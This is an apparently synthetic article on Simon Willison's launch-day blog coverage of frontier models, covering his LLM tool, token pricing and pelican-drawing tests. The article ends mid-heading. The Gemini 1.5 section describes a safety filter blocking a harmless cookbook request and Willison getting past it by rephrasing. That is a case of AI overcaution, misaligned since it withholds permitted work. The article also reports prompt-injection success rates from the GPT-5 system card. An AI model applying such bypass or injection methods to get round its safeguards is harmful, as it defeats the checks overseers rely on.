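# Simon Willison's same-day coverage of frontier model releases

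## The weblog, the LLM tool and the routine of a launch day

Simon Willison is an independent software developer who has kept a weblog since 2002. Much of it now concerns language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, Willison often writes about it the same day. Some posts describe hours of use, some show a drawing or two made by the model, and a few pass on the company's announcement with a short comment.

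### Willison and the weblog

Willison writes in *About me* that he co-created Django, a Python framework for building websites, and created Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and LLM, a command-line tool for working with language models. Before going independent, he was an engineering director at Eventbrite, which had bought a start-up he co-founded. He also coined the term "prompt injection" for a security weakness of systems built on language models. So he reports on launches as a working programmer with his own tools to keep up to date, and his posts focus on what a programmer would ask first: whether the model is available through an API (the interface through which programs send prompts to a company's model, with charges based on use), what it costs, and how it responds to a prompt.

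The weblog carries several kinds of entry. Articles have a title and often run to a thousand words or more, while notes are short and untitled. Link posts comment on a page elsewhere, quotations reproduce a passage from someone else, and "beats" briefly record things like a software release. The archive page for December 2025 lists 153 posts: 12 articles, 43 links, 19 quotations, 6 notes and 73 beats (Willison, 2025). A model launch can appear as any of these kinds of entry.

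A post's form gives some indication of how much work went into it. Willison (2026) covered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a full article, *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, on 9 June 2026. He reported using the model for about five and a half hours and called it "something of a beast", slow and expensive. He covered its successor, Fable 5.2, in a note of about 200 words.

### LLM and its plugins

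LLM is named after the usual abbreviation for "large language model". A user types `llm` and a prompt into a terminal, and the tool sends the prompt to a model and prints the answer.

Datasette's *Changelog* (2026), the release history of LLM, dates version 0.1 to 1 April 2023, with the single line "Initial prototype release". Version 0.2 followed the same day and could record every prompt and response in a database. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, eighteen days before version 0.1, so nothing Willison published that day can have involved the tool. Willison (2023) first announced LLM on 4 April, in *Weeknotes*, as a tool that worked only with ChatGPT and GPT-4. He thought it "probably less useful" than the alternatives and called it "a fun playground for trying out new things".

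Version 0.5 of LLM, released on 12 July 2023, added plugins, which let LLM use other companies' models or models running on the user's own computer. The first three plugins covered 19 models, all of which ran locally except Google's PaLM 2. Most of the support for OpenAI's models stayed in LLM itself, while separate plugins such as llm-anthropic and llm-gemini support other companies' models. An OpenAI launch therefore tends to bring a new version of LLM, and an Anthropic launch a new version of llm-anthropic. Datasette's *Timeline* (2026) lists, for example, LLM 0.36, which added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026.

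### Tokens, effort and pelicans

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. Companies quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output (what the model produces) than for input (what the user sends). Willison's shorthand "$2/$10" means $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Many recent models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The user pays for the tokens this reasoning produces. A comparison grid by Willison (2026) shows the effect on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. For the same 40-token prompt, the model produced 9,153 output tokens at low effort, for 9.16 cents in 1 minute 34 seconds. At high effort it produced 20,305 tokens, for 20.31 cents in 4 minutes 11 seconds.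 The prompt accounted for less than a hundredth of a cent each time.

The prompt in that grid was "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG image is written as text that lists shapes, coordinates and colours, so a model that outputs only text can still produce a picture. Willison calls this prompt his benchmark and gives it to nearly every model he covers. People disagree about whether it measures anything beyond the ability to draw pelicans, and Willison started some of that debate himself.

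### Claude Fable 5.2, step by step

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the technology site Android Authority published a news story late that evening. Willison's note begins by saying that the release happened "today". A topic page by Willison (2026) lists the note between an article dated 9 November and a quotation time-stamped 5:34 am on 10 November. The weblog uses UTC, so a same-day post from an American evening carries the next day's date and can look a day late.

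The note, which Willison (2026) also filed under model releases, opens with two points from other sources. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on models and publishes a ranking, ranked Fable 5.2 first. Anthropic credited the model with solving two open problems in black hole physics, and Willison joked about how ambitious the company's internal benchmarks had become. He tested neither point and clearly attributed each to its source.

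The note next explains that Willison had added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the llm-anthropic plugin. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable without some of the safeguards, and is available only to approved organisations. The note lists, in order, the commands to install LLM, install the plugin, store an Anthropic API key and send the pelican prompt to the new model. A reader with a key could paste them into a terminal and have a drawing within minutes.

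Willison ran the prompt at all five of Anthropic's reasoning efforts (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and linked to the full set. He showed his favorite, which came from xhigh. In a description typical of the genre, he said that the legs were in the right place, the frame was good, the pouch was nice but slightly out of line with the top of the beak, and there were "weird little fingers on the handlebars".

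The max run produced no picture because the model used 128,000 tokens on reasoning, hit its limit and stopped. Willison had seen the same fault in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had both produced a drawing at max effort, so this was a regression for the series. Anthropic's announcement opens with software migrations and Fermat's Last Theorem, but Willison found this defect by trying every setting on a trivial task.

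The note gives the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the $10/$50 of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's announcement has the same figures, as does Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, the Android Authority story. Willison did not put a cost on the failed run, but it is easy to work out:

128,000 tokens × $40 / 1,000,000 = $5.12

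This assumes that Anthropic bills reasoning at the output rate, which an earlier post confirms. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed in the same way in September, Willison put the cost at $1.28, which is the price of 128,000 tokens at that model's output rate of $10 per million. A week after the five-dollar run that produced no image, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also priced at $8/$40, completed its max-effort pelican for 88.71 cents.

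After the formal routine, Willison kept using the model. To help himself remember where the city of Yonkers is, he asked Fable 5.2 at medium effort for a 3D animation, based on real map data, in which Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. His phone had changed "stomps" to "átomos", but the model worked from the intended word. A day later he gave the corrected prompt to Gemini 4 Carbon. Within about a week it had become his second standard test, and by 17 November he was calling it "my most recent benchmark prompt" and had rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol lower on it than Fable and Carbon.

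### What the tool does for the posts, and the posts for the tool

To add a model to a plugin, Willison calls it through the API and checks that an answer comes back. By the time the plugin works, he has used the model and knows where the new interface differs from the old one. Time stamps in Willison's (2026) feed show how close together the plugin release and the post can be. On 17 February 2026 he released llm-anthropic 0.24, with support for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and published his post on that model seven and a half minutes later. In the post he explained that the plugin update had been fiddly because the newest Claude models handled reasoning differently and no longer supported "prefixes", and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had done most of the work. Two days later, llm-gemini 0.29 and his post on Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared 72 seconds apart.

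Willison's wish to write promptly about a new model can also lead him to add features that benefit other users of his software. In April 2026, Willison (2026) added a command to the plugin for OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, so that users could refresh the plugin's list of models on demand. He said he wanted to try Kimi 2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as soon as it appeared on OpenRouter.

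Not every picture on the weblog came from LLM. The first Gemini 3.1 Pro pelican came from Google's web interface, AI Studio, and Willison later updated the post with a run through the plugin that used a more detailed prompt. He published his post on GPT-6.1 Terra, which included drawings, on 26 October 2026, a week before LLM 0.37 listed the model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, he used a general command that works with any service whose API follows OpenAI's format, instead of writing a dedicated plugin.

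The main benefit for readers is that they can repeat the test. Since version 0.24, released in April 2025, LLM has been able to fetch the pelican prompt as a ready-made template, so the user only has to name a model. Few first-day reviews are this easy to check, but the check is loose because a language model usually gives a different answer each time. A second run therefore cannot show that the first drawing was typical. Willison sometimes runs the prompt a second time himself, as he did with Sonnet 4.6, which drew the pelican in a top hat both times. More often the post shows one drawing per setting. Repeating the test costs from about two cents for Gemini 4 Hydrogen at low effort to $1.55 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

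The arrangement also suits Willison, because his instructions for trying a new model include installing his software. This is a milder concern than the more familiar one that reviewers depend on the companies they cover, including for early access.

### How many posts there are

Willison files posts about new models under the tag "llm-release", where "llm" means large language models in general, not his tool. A copy of the tag's page from April 2026 lists 192 posts, and one from mid-November lists 242. That is 50 more in just under seven months, or about seven a month.

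The list is an imperfect record of launch days. The archive page for 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 was released, also includes a link post on the first version of Anthropic's Claude, timed at 8:01 pm (Willison, 2023). Willison notes in brackets underneath that he added it on 25 February 2026 to help fill out the tag. Without that note, readers would take the page for same-day coverage of both companies. A link to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, posted the same evening, does not carry the tag. The tag also covers at least one model that was not on general release. Willison used it for his April 2026 article on Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to a small group of partners.

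Willison also updates posts that he published on launch day. In his post of 16 March 2026 on Mistral Small 4, he wrote that he could not find out how to set the reasoning effort through the API. On 23 March he added an update with a link to the missing documentation. He labels such additions, usually with the word "Update", so readers can tell them from the original text.

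## What was published on the day: GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3 and o1

Willison's routine for covering Fable 5.2 took at least a year and a half to form, and almost none of it appears in his posts on GPT-4. GPT-4 and the three later models in this section are long out of date, so their results matter only as a record of what readers could learn at the time.

### GPT-4, 14 March 2023

Willison's first post about GPT-4, at 5:02 pm, quoted a paragraph from OpenAI's announcement without comment. OpenAI credited the model with "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" and described six months of work to make it more factual and more likely to stay within its limits. At 9:39 pm he linked to the 98-page technical report. He recommended the appendices for their examples of advanced prompts and of harmful answers before and after tuning.

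Willison (2023) published a third post at 12:20 am on the 15th by the weblog's clock, when it was still the afternoon of the 14th in California. It linked to a 25-minute livestream by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Willison was most struck by a demonstration in which Brockman pasted in a copy of the tax code and asked questions that needed step-by-step calculation. Everything in these three posts came from OpenAI, which also chose what to demonstrate.

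Some testing was possible on the day of release. The blog post *GPT-4* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's launch terms, under which text input was available through ChatGPT and an API with a waiting list, and image input was limited to a single partner to start. On 16 March Willison quoted his own prediction that GPT-4 would have many uses in web scraping, the automatic extraction of data from web pages. One of his ideas was to give the model a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it, which hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its partner could have tried in launch week.

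Google released its Bard chatbot on 21 March, a week after GPT-4, and Willison got through the waiting list within a few hours. At 6:25 pm that day he reported that Bard could clearly run searches but did not show the user what it was searching for. Two minutes later he posted some of its travel advice for Tokyo, which was to buy a golden toilet for about 10 million yen.

Willison's first published use of GPT-4 is hard to date, but the best candidate is an addition to his 10 March article, *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet* (Willison, 2023). Before GPT-4 came out, he had asked ChatGPT to summarise four news stories about Taylor Swift at web addresses he had made up. ChatGPT declined three and wrote a convincing summary of the fourth. He later gave GPT-4 the fourth address, and it too invented an article, an opinion piece by Swift on science education. When he gave GPT-4 a real Microsoft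 address and asked it to list the processors on the page, it declined and explained that it could not read live websites. Willison could find no pattern in when it refused and when it made things up.

The addition is undated. He wrote that GPT-4 was "now available in preview", which suggests he added it in the first days or weeks after the release, though launch day can't be ruled out. He was already reusing an old prompt on a new model, as he later did with the pelican prompt.

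The dated evidence starts on 24 March, when Willison (2023) mentioned "past experiments" in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 had written working database queries, in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*. Three days later, in *AI-enhanced development makes me more ambitious with my projects*, Willison (2023) described building a small web server with ChatGPT and mentioned GPT-4 in passing. The first dated post about a use of GPT-4, *GPT-4 for API design research*, came on 6 April, 23 days after the launch. Willison had asked for code showing how different web frameworks match an incoming request to the right piece of a program. He got examples in Python, JavaScript and Go, then in Rust, and published the ones he found most useful.

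Willison may have published a test of GPT-4 four days before its release, under the name Bing. His article of 10 March 2023 tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which searched for the invented Swift story, reported that it was not available and summarised what else it found. On 17 March, *Could you train a ChatGPT-beating model for $85,000* (Willison, 2023) described the chatbot as GPT-4 with the ability to run searches. His 2024 talk *Open Challenges for AI Engineering* also said that the March release had not been people's first exposure to the model.

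Willison's audience for this kind of writing was still small. In his notes of 22 March, he wrote with some surprise that his blog was now partly about AI, and said his new email newsletter had 640 subscribers. He also expected AI launches to take up every Tuesday for the next few years, because AI companies seemed to have settled on that day for them.

### Gemini 1.5, announced 15 February 2024

Willison covered Google's announcement of Gemini 1.5 the same day with a link and two sentences. Willison (2024) saw the news as context length, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Google promised 128,000 tokens in general release and 1 million in a limited preview, and reported research results with 10 million. He equated a million tokens with about seven novels. He reported no test, and few people could have run one because, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Gemini 1.5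 for developers to experiment on* (2024), Google had opened the model only to a limited number of developers and business customers.

The better-known post, *The killer app of Gemini Pro 1.5 is video* (Willison, 2024), came six days later, on 21 February. By then Willison had been using the model for a few days through the AI Studio web interface. He had no API access, so he did not use LLM. He first filled the context with material from his blog, then tried video. He reported good results from the blog material but did not describe them. Google's team was still fixing bugs in video uploads that morning.

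Willison filmed one of his bookshelves for seven seconds and asked Gemini for a "JSON array of books in this video". Gemini answered with a plain list of 21 books and converted it to JSON, a common format for structured data, when he asked again. It gave the full title and author of one book even though a squirrel ornament hid everything but the words "Site-Seeing". The clip panned fast and was blurred in places, and Willison thought Gemini had done about as well as he could have.

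Willison found one invented entry, *The Personal MBA*, a book he did not own. The closest thing in the video was a few blurry frames of *The Beermat Entrepreneur*. He missed at least one other mistake. Gemini credited Steve Grand's *Growing Up with Lucy* to April Henry. He also uploaded the first frame of the video as a still image, with no prompt, and Gemini named eleven books in it. Six of them are not in the list of 21 from the video. Willison did not say whether Gemini had missed books in the video that were legible in its first frame or had made some up from the still image.

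The second clip ran for 22 seconds along a shelf of cookbooks. Gemini returned nothing, and AI Studio showed a warning of a high probability of dangerous content. Willison guessed that the word "cocktail" on a book's spine had set off the filter. He turned every safety setting down to low and tried again, apparently without success. Then he typed "go on give me that JSON" and received 53 entries, 23 of them with no author. He called the results "pretty astounding" but, unlike with the first list, did not report checking them against the shelf.

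The most careful part of the article is a calculation at the end. Willison had assumed that the model handled video differently from images, because a clip used so few tokens, until a discussion on the forum Hacker News changed his mind. He uploaded a single frame, which took 258 tokens. Google's technical report gave 684,000 tokens for a silent film of 2,674 frames, sampled at one frame per second. The numbers agree:

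684,000 / 2,674 ≈ 256 tokens per frame

1,841 / 258 ≈ 7.1 frames for the 7-second clip

6,049 / 258 ≈ 23.4 frames for the 22-second clip

So Gemini had read the first bookshelf from about seven still photographs. The ability Willison praised was largely image reading, combined with room for many images. A comment on the LessWrong post *the one and a half gemini* draws the same conclusion from this "simple test". Anyone with access to the model could repeat the arithmetic, but they couldn't check the lists of books without going to Willison's shelf.

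Willison (2024) did not add Gemini 1.5 Pro to LLM until 28 March, six weeks after the announcement, when he released version 0.1a1 of the llm-gemini plugin. Google was then beginning to offer the model more widely in early access. LLM could not yet send images to a model, so plugin users got the long context but could not repeat the bookshelf experiment.

Within three months, Google was using that experiment to promote the model. On 14 May, it showed an introductory video at the keynote of I/O, its annual developer conference. Willison (2024) noted that he appeared in the video for a few seconds, talking about indexing his bookshelf. The squirrel nutcracker also appeared. Google's use of an outside developer's hands-on report is relevant to the later criticism that he is close to the companies he covers.

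### Claude 3, 4 March 2024

Anthropic's Claude 3 came out less than two weeks after the bookshelf article, in three sizes called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. At 6:34 pm Willison (2024) published a link post, mostly about prices. He reported that Opus, the largest, had benchmark scores consistently above GPT-4's, and labelled those scores "self-reported". If they were right, he thought, this was the first time another company had managed it in the "12+ months" since GPT-4's release. (It was ten days short of twelve months.)

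The price comparison was his own contribution. He set Anthropic's prices per million tokens beside OpenAI's for the same day. The last column works out what a request with 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would have cost at those prices, dearest first:

| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 32K | $60 | $120 | 42 cents |
| GPT-4 8K | $30 | $60 | 21 cents |
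| Claude 3 Opus | $15 | $75 | 15 cents |
| GPT-4 Turbo (128K) | $10 | $30 | 8 cents |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | $3 | $15 | 3 cents |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.50 | $1.50 | 0.4 cents |
| Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 | $1.25 | 0.25 cents |

He described Opus as comparable in price with GPT-4. Opus cost $15 less per million tokens of input and $15 more per million of output than the 8K version of GPT-4, which was limited to about 8,000 tokens, so the two cost the same when the prompt and the answer were equally long. Opus was cheaper when the prompt was longer than the answer, as when summarising a document. GPT-4 Turbo was cheaper than Opus in every case. Sonnet was cheaper than any version of GPT-4, and Haiku, which was not yet available through the API, would be cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

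Twelve minutes later, at 6:46 pm, he announced llm-claude-3, a plugin for the new models. A reader with an Anthropic key could now check the prices and then prompt the models right away. The announcement was one sentence long, and neither post included a prompt, an answer or anything he had seen while building the plugin.

Accounts of Willison using Claude 3 appeared within weeks. In *Two Worthwhile Reads From Simon Willison*, Ivers describes how Willison used Claude 3 Opus through LLM, along with ChatGPT, to turn an awkward mapping file into a usable outline of the Adirondack Park in New York State in about six minutes. That article dates from 22 March, and by early April Willison had built a whole command-line tool with Opus. This suggests he found the model as useful as Anthropic's scores implied, though he had only those scores to go on at launch.

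### o1, 12 September 2024

OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were a new kind of product, and Willison published a full 1,568-word article about them on the day of their release. At 11:20 pm that day, he also released LLM 0.16, which supported both models (Willison, 2024).

Much of *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) explained how the models worked. Users had known since 2022 that a language model often does better if told to think step by step, writing out intermediate stages before it answers. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train o1 to do this unprompted and to try another approach when the first one fails. Willison warned that o1 was not a simple step up from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, because it cost more and took longer to respond. He disliked the term "reasoning", which he thought had no solid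 definition for language models, but accepted it as good enough.

Willison picked out the limits in OpenAI's documentation that a programmer would meet first. API access was open only to "tier 5" customers, who had spent at least $1,000. The models accepted no images and no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer sets in advance), could not use tools, and could not stream an answer as they produced it. A reply might take several minutes. OpenAI also advised developers who supply background documents with a question to include only the most relevant ones. Willison pointed out that this reversed the usual advice to include as many as possible.

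Willison wrote mainly about reasoning tokens, which OpenAI charged for as output although the API did not return them. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for suitable prompts. To make room, it had raised the output limit to 32,768 tokens for o1-preview and 65,536 for o1-mini, compared with 16,384 for GPT-4o. Willison called the increase dramatic, but an o1-preview response that used 25,000 reasoning tokens would have only 7,768 left for the visible answer, less than half of GPT-4o's limit.

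The article contained no price per token, a surprising gap after the Claude 3 post. Willison filled it indirectly in March 2025, when Willison described o1-pro, at $150 for input and $600 for output, as ten times the price of o1-preview. That puts o1-preview's output at $60 per million tokens and the suggested allowance at:

25,000 × $60 / 1,000,000 = $1.50

The customer pays that $1.50 for reasoning text they never see. OpenAI said it hid the text because it wanted to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, which meant not training it to be presentable, and did not want to show users the result. It also cited competitive advantage, which Willison took to mean stopping other companies from training their models on the reasoning. He was "not at all happy" with the decision. He argued that developers need to see how a model arrived at an answer, and called hiding this "a big step backwards".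 ChatGPT did show some steps, but as a summary written for the user.

Willison's examples all came from other people. OpenAI supplied several, including a crossword and a chemistry calculation, along with two longer guides that he found a little hard to follow. He also asked on Twitter for prompts that had failed on GPT-4o but worked on o1-preview, and picked two. In one, Matthew Berman asked the model how many words were in its reply, and after ten seconds it correctly answered, "There are seven words in this sentence." In the other, Fabian Stelzer asked it to explain an absurd joke about two cows. Willison also linked to Ethan Mollick, who had used the models for a few weeks before release and had tried a crossword of his own. Willison admitted that great examples were "a bit thin on the ground", and quoted the OpenAI researcher Jason Wei on how hard it was to find prompts that showed the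 difference from GPT-4o.

Willison left open what the o1 models were good for. He expected to keep using mostly GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet while people worked out when o1 was worth using. He also predicted that other laboratories, including those that publish their models' weights for anyone to run, would copy o1's approach. By the end of January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had done so with R1, which showed its reasoning to the user.

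Willison's point about hidden tokens also held in March 2025, when he gave o1-pro the pelican prompt. The drawing cost 94.335 cents, including about 42 cents for reasoning, which used 704 of the 1,552 output tokens. He had to send the request by hand because o1-pro worked only with a newer OpenAI interface that his LLM tool did not yet support.

### What set the pace

How quickly Willison could support a new model in LLM, his command-line tool, depended heavily on when the company opened its API. LLM did not yet exist when GPT-4 came out. He released a Claude 3 plugin on launch day because Anthropic had immediately opened its API for two of the three models. Google had announced Gemini 1.5 earlier but at first gave him access only through a web page, so he could not offer a plugin for it until more than three weeks after the Claude 3 one.

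When o1 was released in September 2024, Willison explained the same day which requests it would reject and why the bill might be higher than the answer suggested. Programmers could also install a version of LLM that worked with o1 that day, but using the model required an account with $1,000 of past spending. Willison didn't publish his own results with any of these four models until at least several days after release, with the possible exception of an undated GPT-4 test.

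## First verdicts and later ones: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra

When o1 came out, Willison had no results of his own to publish. By 2025 he often did, because companies let him use their models before release, and some readers suspected that early access made him too kind. Three launches make it possible to check this, because he published an early opinion of each model and was still writing about it weeks or months later.

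### GPT-5, 7 August 2025

Willison had been using GPT-5 for two weeks when OpenAI released it, as he disclosed in the first sentence of his launch-day article, *GPT-5* (Willison, 2025). He called GPT-5 "my new favorite model" and wrote that it rarely made mistakes and that he had never wanted to rerun a prompt on another model to get a better answer. He also said twice that it was not a dramatic advance on existing models.

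Much of the rest came from OpenAI's documents. Willison put GPT-5's price, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, into a 21-row table of prices from OpenAI and its competitors. He reported that GPT-5 sorted the table incorrectly until he told it to use Python.

He was more critical of the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks. Outside testers had tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Given up to ten attempts, they succeeded against GPT-5's reasoning model 56.8% of the time, compared with 62.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 92.2% for the worst model in the chart. Willison acknowledged the improvement but called this part of the card "pretty weak sauce" and warned developers that more than half of the attacks had still succeeded.

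Willison also appeared in OpenAI's publicity, as he had in Google's the year before. In a note posted about an hour and a half after the article, Willison (2025) said that OpenAI had invited him and four other developers, Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang, to its headquarters. He had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release. A professional crew filmed the five developers trying the models for a couple of hours, and OpenAI paid all five for that time. The main article links to the video and to Willison's disclosures but doesn't mention the payment.

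The public was much less happy with GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance, and quoted the critic Gary Marcus calling the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". OpenAI had also removed older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who had lost a working routine, and others who felt they had lost a friend.

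Some of the trouble came from the router, the component that decides which version of GPT-5 answers a question in ChatGPT. On 8 August Willison (2025) quoted an update in which OpenAI said the router had been broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI also promised that paying users could keep GPT-4o. A day later Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis at high reasoning effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. People who did not know how to choose could get either, even within one conversation.

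Willison had mainly tested the full model, so his verdict was on a model that many ChatGPT users were not reliably getting. In the launch article he had called the ChatGPT version "a weird hybrid" and quoted OpenAI's description of the router, but he reported no test of how well it chose between models. He had used GPT-5 for two weeks and reproduced OpenAI's table of which old models the new ones would replace, but GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT on launch day still surprised him. The next post in his GPT-5 series is called *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*.

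His opinion of the model itself held up better. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a later summary of reactions, credits GPT-5 with speed, usefulness and fewer hallucinations, and attributes much of the disappointment to hype and the name, which is close to what Willison had written. In September he called GPT-5 Thinking "shockingly good at search", and he still relied on it for complicated research questions when he wrote his review of the year, *2025* (Willison, 2025). That review also has a section on how OpenAI had lost its lead.

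Willison's claim about hallucinations caused him the most trouble. He wrote that he had not yet seen one from GPT-5, and that the same had recently been true of Claude 4 and o3. In the Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, one reader replied that Claude 4 hallucinated daily. Another had asked Claude Sonnet 4 to find first-person passages in a document and got back a list of sentences containing "they". Willison considered that a dumb mistake rather than a hallucination, by which he meant an invented fact about the world. About 85% of the roughly 1,900 people who answered his Twitter poll agreed with him.

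Willison added a clarification to the article and, more importantly, agreed with a reader's suggestion that he saw few hallucinations because of how he used the models. He instinctively avoided risky requests, such as asking a model without web search for academic citations, so his two weeks of use were a poor guide to what a less experienced user would see.

### Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025

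On the day GPT-5 came out, Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* that release day was the worst day to review a model. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, a blog post from the following week, warns against very confident statements in the first few days after a release. It describes people briefly hyping each new flagship model and then finding its faults. Willison was suitably cautious about Opus 4.5, but he still had to revise his opinion upwards.

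Anthropic gave Willison a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 over the weekend before its release. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) describes how he used it on sqlite-utils, his software for working with databases. In two days, Opus did most of the work on a new alpha release, including several large restructurings of the code, with 2,022 additions and 1,173 deletions across 39 files. The preview expired at 8 pm on Sunday with a few issues left to fix, so Willison went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

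He thought Opus 4.5 was clearly excellent, but he was not confident that his work had revealed a meaningful difference between the two models, and he mostly blamed himself for this. He used to keep a collection of tasks that were just too hard for the best models, but newer models had solved them one by one. He wanted AI companies to publish prompts that failed on their previous model and worked on the new one, which would excite him more than a benchmark gain of a few percentage points.

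The weekend was also a weak comparison of the two models, because Opus had already done the big restructurings when Sonnet started on the improved code and the remaining tasks. Sonnet may have kept pace because its tasks were easier.

Six weeks later Willison had a much higher opinion of the models from that period. On 4 January Willison (2026) wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 represented "an inflection point", where incremental improvements had suddenly opened up many harder coding problems. He returned to this at a conference in May, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026). The real news of November, he said, was that coding agents had gone from often working to mostly working, and it had taken "a little while" for this to become clear. (A coding agent is a system in which a model writes code, runs it and corrects it.)

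In between, he had given the models harder jobs. In December he asked GPT-5.2 to translate an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript with as little effort from him as possible. It took four and a half hours and went better than he expected. Over the holidays he started far more ambitious projects. He probably learned so little from the sqlite-utils weekend because an older model could already do that work well, which left a better one little room to stand out.

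Willison was slightly inconsistent about which models were involved. His January note places GPT-5.2 in November, but his May list of November models omits it, and his tag page on the subject names GPT-5.1 instead. His posts on the releases of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 also carry the tag, "november-2025-inflection", but do not mention any inflection. On the day GPT-5.1 reached the API, he thought its pelicans were worse than GPT-5's because the bicycles had fewer spokes. Readers who find these posts through the tag could wrongly assume that he recognized the inflection at the time.

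Other programmers noticed the same change, although Willison chose which of them to quote. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December". Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, judged Opus 4.5 an order of magnitude better than coding models released just months earlier. He was annoyed that he couldn't say so without sounding like a "hype booster".

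Willison admitted in May that he had got over-excited during the holidays. One of his projects was a JavaScript interpreter in Python that nobody needed and that he described as buggy, slow and insecure. He has quietly retired quite a few of the others. He wrote the January note during this period, so if enthusiasm distorted either of his verdicts on Opus 4.5, it was more likely the second.

### GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026

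OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and Willison did not have access. Near the start of *GPT-6 Astra*, Willison (2026) said he had not tried the model and so did not have much to say. He had done much the same in July, when Claude Opus 5 came out on a day he had spent kayaking with sea otters.

Without access, Willison could only pass on other people's results. A Hacker News commenter, moralestapia, had already objected to this under the GPT-5 article, complaining that Willison was paraphrasing OpenAI's publicity and had not mentioned benchmarks. Willison apologised for not stating that independent benchmarks were unavailable. He explained that he had said so at so many launches that he assumed readers already knew.

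In the Astra post, Willison did give readers some help in judging OpenAI's numbers. He called them "self-reported" and added a caveat to the most impressive one, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March. Astra got that score with a custom harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The harness kept the model's reasoning between requests and shortened long conversations so that it could continue. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, and the run cost more, $26,000 compared with $19,000.

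Willison pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published score on the test, so readers could not yet compare it with Astra. He also quoted Artificial Analysis, which gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1.

Willison was less careful with the security scores. He called Astra "a beast at security tasks", citing results such as 100% on ExploitBench, but did not discuss how the tests were run. He also suggested, based on OpenAI's own benchmark, that the company might have overcome one of the persistent problems with long prompts. He had asked a better question a month earlier, about an internal version of Astra that had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. He wanted to know how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without getting a solution.

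Willison got access to Astra the following afternoon and published *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) the same day. The grid shows Astra's drawings at five levels of reasoning effort beside those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. He preferred every Astra pelican to Sol's best, although Astra did not reliably put the bird's legs on both sides of the bicycle frame below max effort.

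The cheapest Astra drawing cost 9.55 cents. Astra's output price was $50 per million tokens and Sol's was $30, so, ignoring the tiny cost of the prompt, the same money would buy:

Astra: $0.0955 / $50 × 1,000,000 = 1,910 output tokens

Sol: $0.0955 / $30 × 1,000,000 ≈ 3,183 output tokens

Sol could produce two-thirds more output for the same money, but Willison thought it drew a much worse pelican. A developer comparing only the two price lists would have missed this. The comparison covers only one task, with one drawing at each setting.

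The grid also showed that the prompt was 16 tokens long for Astra and Luna but 26 for Sol and Terra. Willison wondered if Astra and Luna were more closely related than OpenAI had disclosed. The matching counts suggest that the two models divide text into tokens in the same way, but this does not show that they have a common origin.

His later posts on Astra were also favourable and covered more demanding work. He had it build scenes in the 3D program Blender, including a jewelled egg modelled on a picture, which took just under 18 minutes. But when Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models within about an hour of each other later in September, he warned that it would take a while to assess them well.

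### What the companies give

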